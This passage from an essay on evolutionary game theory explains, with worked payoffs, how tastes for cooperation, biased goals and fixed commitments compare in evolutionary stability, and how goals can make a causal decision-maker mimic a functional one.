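A taste for cooperating can also sustain cooperation in some Prisoner's Dilemmas. Suppose exploiting a cooperator earns 9 instead of 10, so that defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector. An agent who values cooperating at 2.6 then wants to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. If she thinks the other is equally likely to do either, she expects 6.6 from cooperating, including the 2.6, and 6.5 from defecting. In Norman's model, two such agents cooperate and earn 7 each, but they defect against causal agents, who therefore earn 4. With the usual payoff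 of 10, a taste worth less than 3 has no effect, and a stronger one makes the agent cooperate with defectors too.

Norman proves that tastes which support cooperation are stable in Prisoner's Dilemmas of the first kind, but only in the weak sense that a population which starts nearby stays nearby. One reason the stability is only weak is that unconditional cooperators can drift in.

### When a goal can stand in for a rule

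Against some opponents, an agent with a biased goal can act exactly like an agent committed to a fixed act. In the number game, the best number to commit to against a causal rival is 6.43. An agent with a bias of 0.80 also picks 6.43 against a causal rival, so the committed and biased agents both earn 36.16. But when two committed agents meet, they stay at 6.43 and earn 34.44 each, while two biased agents take each other's bias into account, lower their numbers to 6.32 and earn 34.88 each.

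Models that allow only one of the two can therefore mislead. When *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* added agents with fixed acts, agents who care about others' payoffs were no longer the only stable ones. The overconfident players above show how this can happen. They all pick 6.32 and earn 34.9. A newcomer who has no goal and always picks 6.32 earns the same, so her type can drift in. If most of the population becomes her type, an unbiased causal agent earns 35.06 against them, because they don't react to him, and he spreads.

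If best-replying lowers payoffs even slightly compared with following a fixed act, the only stable type is the agent who always plays the act that unbiased players would choose in equilibrium, which is 6 in this game. Selfish causal agents and biased agents disappear, though the population behaves as if everyone were a selfish causal agent. Newcomers with a secret handshake can't invade, because they need a more complex rule to tell incumbents from fellow newcomers.

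Agents who play many different games are in a different position, because a fixed act that works in one may fail in the next. The same paper simulates agents who play two games, one where a player's act helps the other player and one where it harms them. An agent can inherit either a separate act for each game or a single degree of altruism or spite for both, and each extra inherited number lowers its payoff. If that penalty is large enough and the games differ enough, agents with a single general goal take over. They become altruistic when helpful games are common and spiteful when harmful ones are. The paper concedes that the required penalty may look unrealistically large, but argues that adapting afresh to every situation could plausibly lower payoffs that much.

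An agent's goals can also make it act as if it followed a different decision theory, as Schwarz noted. A causal agent that values another's payoff as much as its own, but only if the other shares this goal, earns exactly what a functional agent earns in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Newcomb's problem involves no other player's payoff, so there the same agent takes both boxes unless it also values leaving the second box at more than $1,000. The causal agent therefore needs a new goal for each problem, while a functional agent uses the same procedure for both.
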